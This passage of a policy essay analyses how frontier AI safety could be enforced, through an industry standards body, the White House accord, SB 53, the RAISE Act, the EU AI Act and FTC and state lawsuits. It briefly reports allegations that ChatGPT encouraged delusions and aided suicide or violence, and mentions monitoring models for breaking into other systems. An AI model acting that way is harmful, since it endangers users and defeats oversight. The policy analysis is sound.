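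Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

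| | FINRA | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by federal law | Only to stay in the trade association | Not at first; later, to deploy in the United States | No law requires it |
| Who supervises the body? | The SEC | Nobody in government | The federal government | Nobody in government |
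| What happens to a company that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No set penalty | Eventually, it can't deploy the model | Not announced |

A voluntary body can't impose a penalty larger than the value of membership, because a company would resign instead. If certification brings a developer $60 million in extra sales and one of the authority's rules would cost it $100 million, the developer will leave or threaten to, and the authority will have to drop the rule or lose the member. Governments and large customers could strengthen the authority by buying only from certified developers, which would make leaving more expensive. Compulsory membership goes further, because a developer that left could lose its entire American business.

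Smaller developers have the opposite worry, that the authority will be strong and its founders will use it against them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, but the danger is real. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered a proposal to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

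The founders of an AI authority could do something similar more easily, for instance by requiring a security system that costs $500 million. Hassabis's proposal offers some protection because it would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers a voice on the board. Government supervision would also help the founders. Rivals who privately agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case, and they would have a better defence if a public agency had approved the rule.

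### Who pays and who supervises

Both the companies' money and the president's power could compromise a standards body. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry most about the money and propose splitting the work into three parts. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations, with guaranteed access to both internal and released models.

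A public majority on FINRA's board may not be enough to protect its standards, because public governors' interests can shift over time, and the board's priorities with them. Funding a standards body independently of the industry it oversees does more to protect the standards than adding another independent director, but neutral funding is hard to find. Congress can cut a public budget, and some of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people with stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to the field, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

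A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for audit inspections, may solve most of this problem. Since 2002, listed companies have also had to pay a levy to fund the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. The money comes from industry, so it would fail the test that Nguyen and colleagues set, but the power to stop paying probably threatens the standards more than the source of the money does.

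In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) is more worried about presidential control. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, as a new AI agency would. Gadinis would instead have an independent body write a standard and outside auditors check that developers follow it, as in accounting.

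An association of professional bodies began setting international accounting standards in 1973. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the governing body, but it cannot veto the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require their use.

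Such a board can also yield to political pressure, as the international board did in October 2008. Pressed by the European Union, it skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets so that they no longer had to report falling market values in their profits. Deutsche Bank used the change to avoid €845 million of write-downs in one quarter. Accounting standards bind companies because governments require their use, so an AI standard would still need a law requiring it or customers who insisted on it.

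Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, draws a more sceptical lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could play a narrow part but insists that public oversight has to lead. One of his concerns is that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

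The argument for delegating anyway is that government lacks the staff and speed to do the work. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas presents this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He calls it serious but incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

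One such barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency supervises it. In 2023, FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. A federal appeals court blocked the expulsion in 2024, holding that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that expulsion without prior SEC review gave a private body too much power. FINRA may still expel members, but the SEC must be able to review an expulsion before it puts a firm out of business.

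A private AI authority can be independent of the president, but it can't force a developer to join or obey. If Congress gives it compulsory power, a federal agency must have the last word, and the president controls the agency. One argument for leaving some enforcement to the states is that no president can dismiss a state attorney general, and voters in most states elect theirs separately from the governor.

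### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the federal government chose a voluntary promise. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

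- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

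Large banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, and a company that did all this well would be safer than one that didn't. The third and fourth layers also go further than many developers' earlier promises. But a bank has a public supervisor who can order it to fix a fault. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, everyone reports to the company's own board, and the company presumably chooses the auditor.

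The accord "does not create legally binding rules" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves room for later legislation. Without such legislation, a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment, the president's displeasure and perhaps a claim that it misled its customers.

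### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the dangers of internal use. The statute lists these topics but lets each developer decide how to address them.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Read literally, this would let a developer loosen a threshold on June 1, release a model under it on June 10 and explain the change on June 30. This requirement is far weaker than a rule that applies a looser threshold only to later models.

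The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation.

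That maximum is small next to the $100 million that the invented company in the first section stood to gain by skipping its safeguards. Even if the attorney general were certain to catch the company and win the full amount, p × L for one violation would be $1 million. The state would have to prove more than 100 separate violations before the fines alone outweighed the gain. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a premature release might count as one violation or as one for each safeguard the company skipped.

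SB 53 can still have a larger effect through the other terms in the test, such as the chance that outsiders will act. The invented company faced a 0.4 chance of outside action and a loss of $400 million if it happened, mostly from lost customers and bad press. The fine adds only $400,000 to its expected loss. If the attorney general's power to investigate also raised the chance to 0.5, the expected loss would rise by another $40 million. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers can also raise that chance.

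The fine is large enough to deter developers from neglecting the cheaper duties. If a developer could save $200,000 by not preparing a report but faced a 40% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $400,000, twice what it saved. SB 53 will therefore probably get developers to produce the required documents. Whether a developer keeps an expensive promise in one of them will depend mainly on what it would lose, apart from the fine, if it were caught breaking that promise.

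New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court would have decided what was unreasonable. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to SB 53.

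The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York gained faster incident reporting and a specialised office, but gave up the only rule whose content developers would not have written themselves.

The European Union relies less on what developers write themselves. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing a model itself, ordering a provider to reduce a risk, or restricting or withdrawing the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual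 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice write their own frameworks and set their own risk levels, much as in California. But the code names four dangers they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

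The next table applies the three laws to the invented company, on the assumption that its worldwide revenue is $10 billion a year.

| Law | Main standard | Maximum fine for one violation | Chance of that fine needed to outweigh a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's framework | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's framework | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Not even certainty is enough |
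| EU AI Act | Duties in the act, which the Commission interprets | $300 million | More than one in three |

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and the Commission has to show that a violation was intentional or negligent. It also has few experts compared with the companies it supervises. The larger difference from SB 53 is that the Commission can find a framework inadequate even if the developer followed it fully. Under SB 53, California can object if a framework omits a required topic, but it has little basis to object to a weak threshold that the developer described clearly and followed.

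### Why a vague promise is safer

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose the fictional Halden Labs writes in its framework that it will run a particular three-week cyber test before every release, while a rival promises only "appropriate testing". Both skip the test before a rushed release. The attorney general can sue Halden Labs for breaking its framework, but would struggle to show that the rival broke its promise. The next year, Halden Labs' lawyers will recommend the rival's vaguer wording.

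Courts have encouraged this kind of drafting elsewhere. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated the company's published standards of conduct. Investors who had lost money sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting those standards. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because it considered the code "inherently aspirational". American law requires listed companies to disclose whether they have an ethics code, but investors could not rely on Hewlett-Packard's as a statement of how its chief executive behaved.

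Nobody has shown that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a conditional one a month after the law took effect, but it gave competition as its main reason, which would have applied without the law. Some pressures also favor precision. Business customers may prefer a developer that commits itself clearly, and a framework with almost no content attracts criticism. Still, the OpenAI dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much an ambiguous sentence can protect a developer.

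A minimum standard written by someone else would change developers' incentives. If the law required every large developer to run the three-week cyber test, Halden Labs and its rival would be equally liable for skipping it, and Halden Labs would lose nothing by describing the test precisely. It would also gain less from skipping the test, because it would no longer fear that its rival would skip it and save three weeks.

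A minimum standard would not by itself encourage developers to promise more than the minimum. A legislature could address this by punishing breaches of the minimum heavily and breaches of stricter voluntary promises more lightly. A developer that missed one of its own higher targets might escape a penalty if it reported the failure promptly, but face a large one if it hid the failure. This would make it less risky to promise more, while still letting the public know when a developer fell short.

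The standard would also have to change quickly. Tests that separated safe from dangerous models in 2025 may be useless now, and a legislature can't rewrite a statute every three months. An industry body is well suited to drafting these tests, as long as a public authority can reject weak ones.

The planned Standards Authority could gain some legal influence even without supervision. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the authority published a precise test and a developer wrote it into its framework, California could enforce it. But the attorney general would then be enforcing a standard that no public official had approved, written by a body that three of the largest developers had set up.

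### Safety statements as evidence of deception

Consumer protection law lets officials act against deceptive safety promises without a special AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company over a deceptive statement, meaning one likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also sue over an unfair practice, even if the company promised nothing. For an unfairness claim, the FTC must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

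The FTC used both powers to build much of American privacy law. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised to protect customers' information and then revealed the e-mail addresses of 669 people who had signed up for a medication reminder. Companies could avoid such cases by writing weaker privacy policies. In 2005, however, the FTC charged the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club with unfairness for failing to secure customers' card data, without alleging a broken promise. From then on, a company with a vague policy or none could still be liable for poor security. An unfairness case over AI could create a similar minimum standard.

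On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation had begun in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026). The agency also planned to ask METR for information. In early October it was reportedly drafting legal demands for documents and testimony, but there were no reports that it had sent them. It had not accused any company of breaking the law or disclosed which products or statements it was examining.

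An inquiry like this can cover only some of a developer's promises. A business that buys an AI agent because the seller described it as "isolated" has a good claim if the agent can access the internet. It would be harder to show that a paragraph about pausing reinforcement learning influenced anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. The FTC's independence is also in doubt, since *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned one of its commissioners and the president has told AI companies to police themselves.

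The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. Under a similar order, an AI developer would need the FTC's or a court's agreement to change a promise that it could previously amend on its own.

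States can often seek penalties for a first violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, calculated at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a court counted an AI company's misleading safety statements this way, the penalty could be hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

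Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

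These suits concern what OpenAI told consumers about its product, while the Preparedness Framework deals with different dangers. California's suit of November 16 is closer to the framework's subject. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). That claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so a vaguer framework would do little to protect OpenAI against it. No court has yet tried the allegations in any of these suits.
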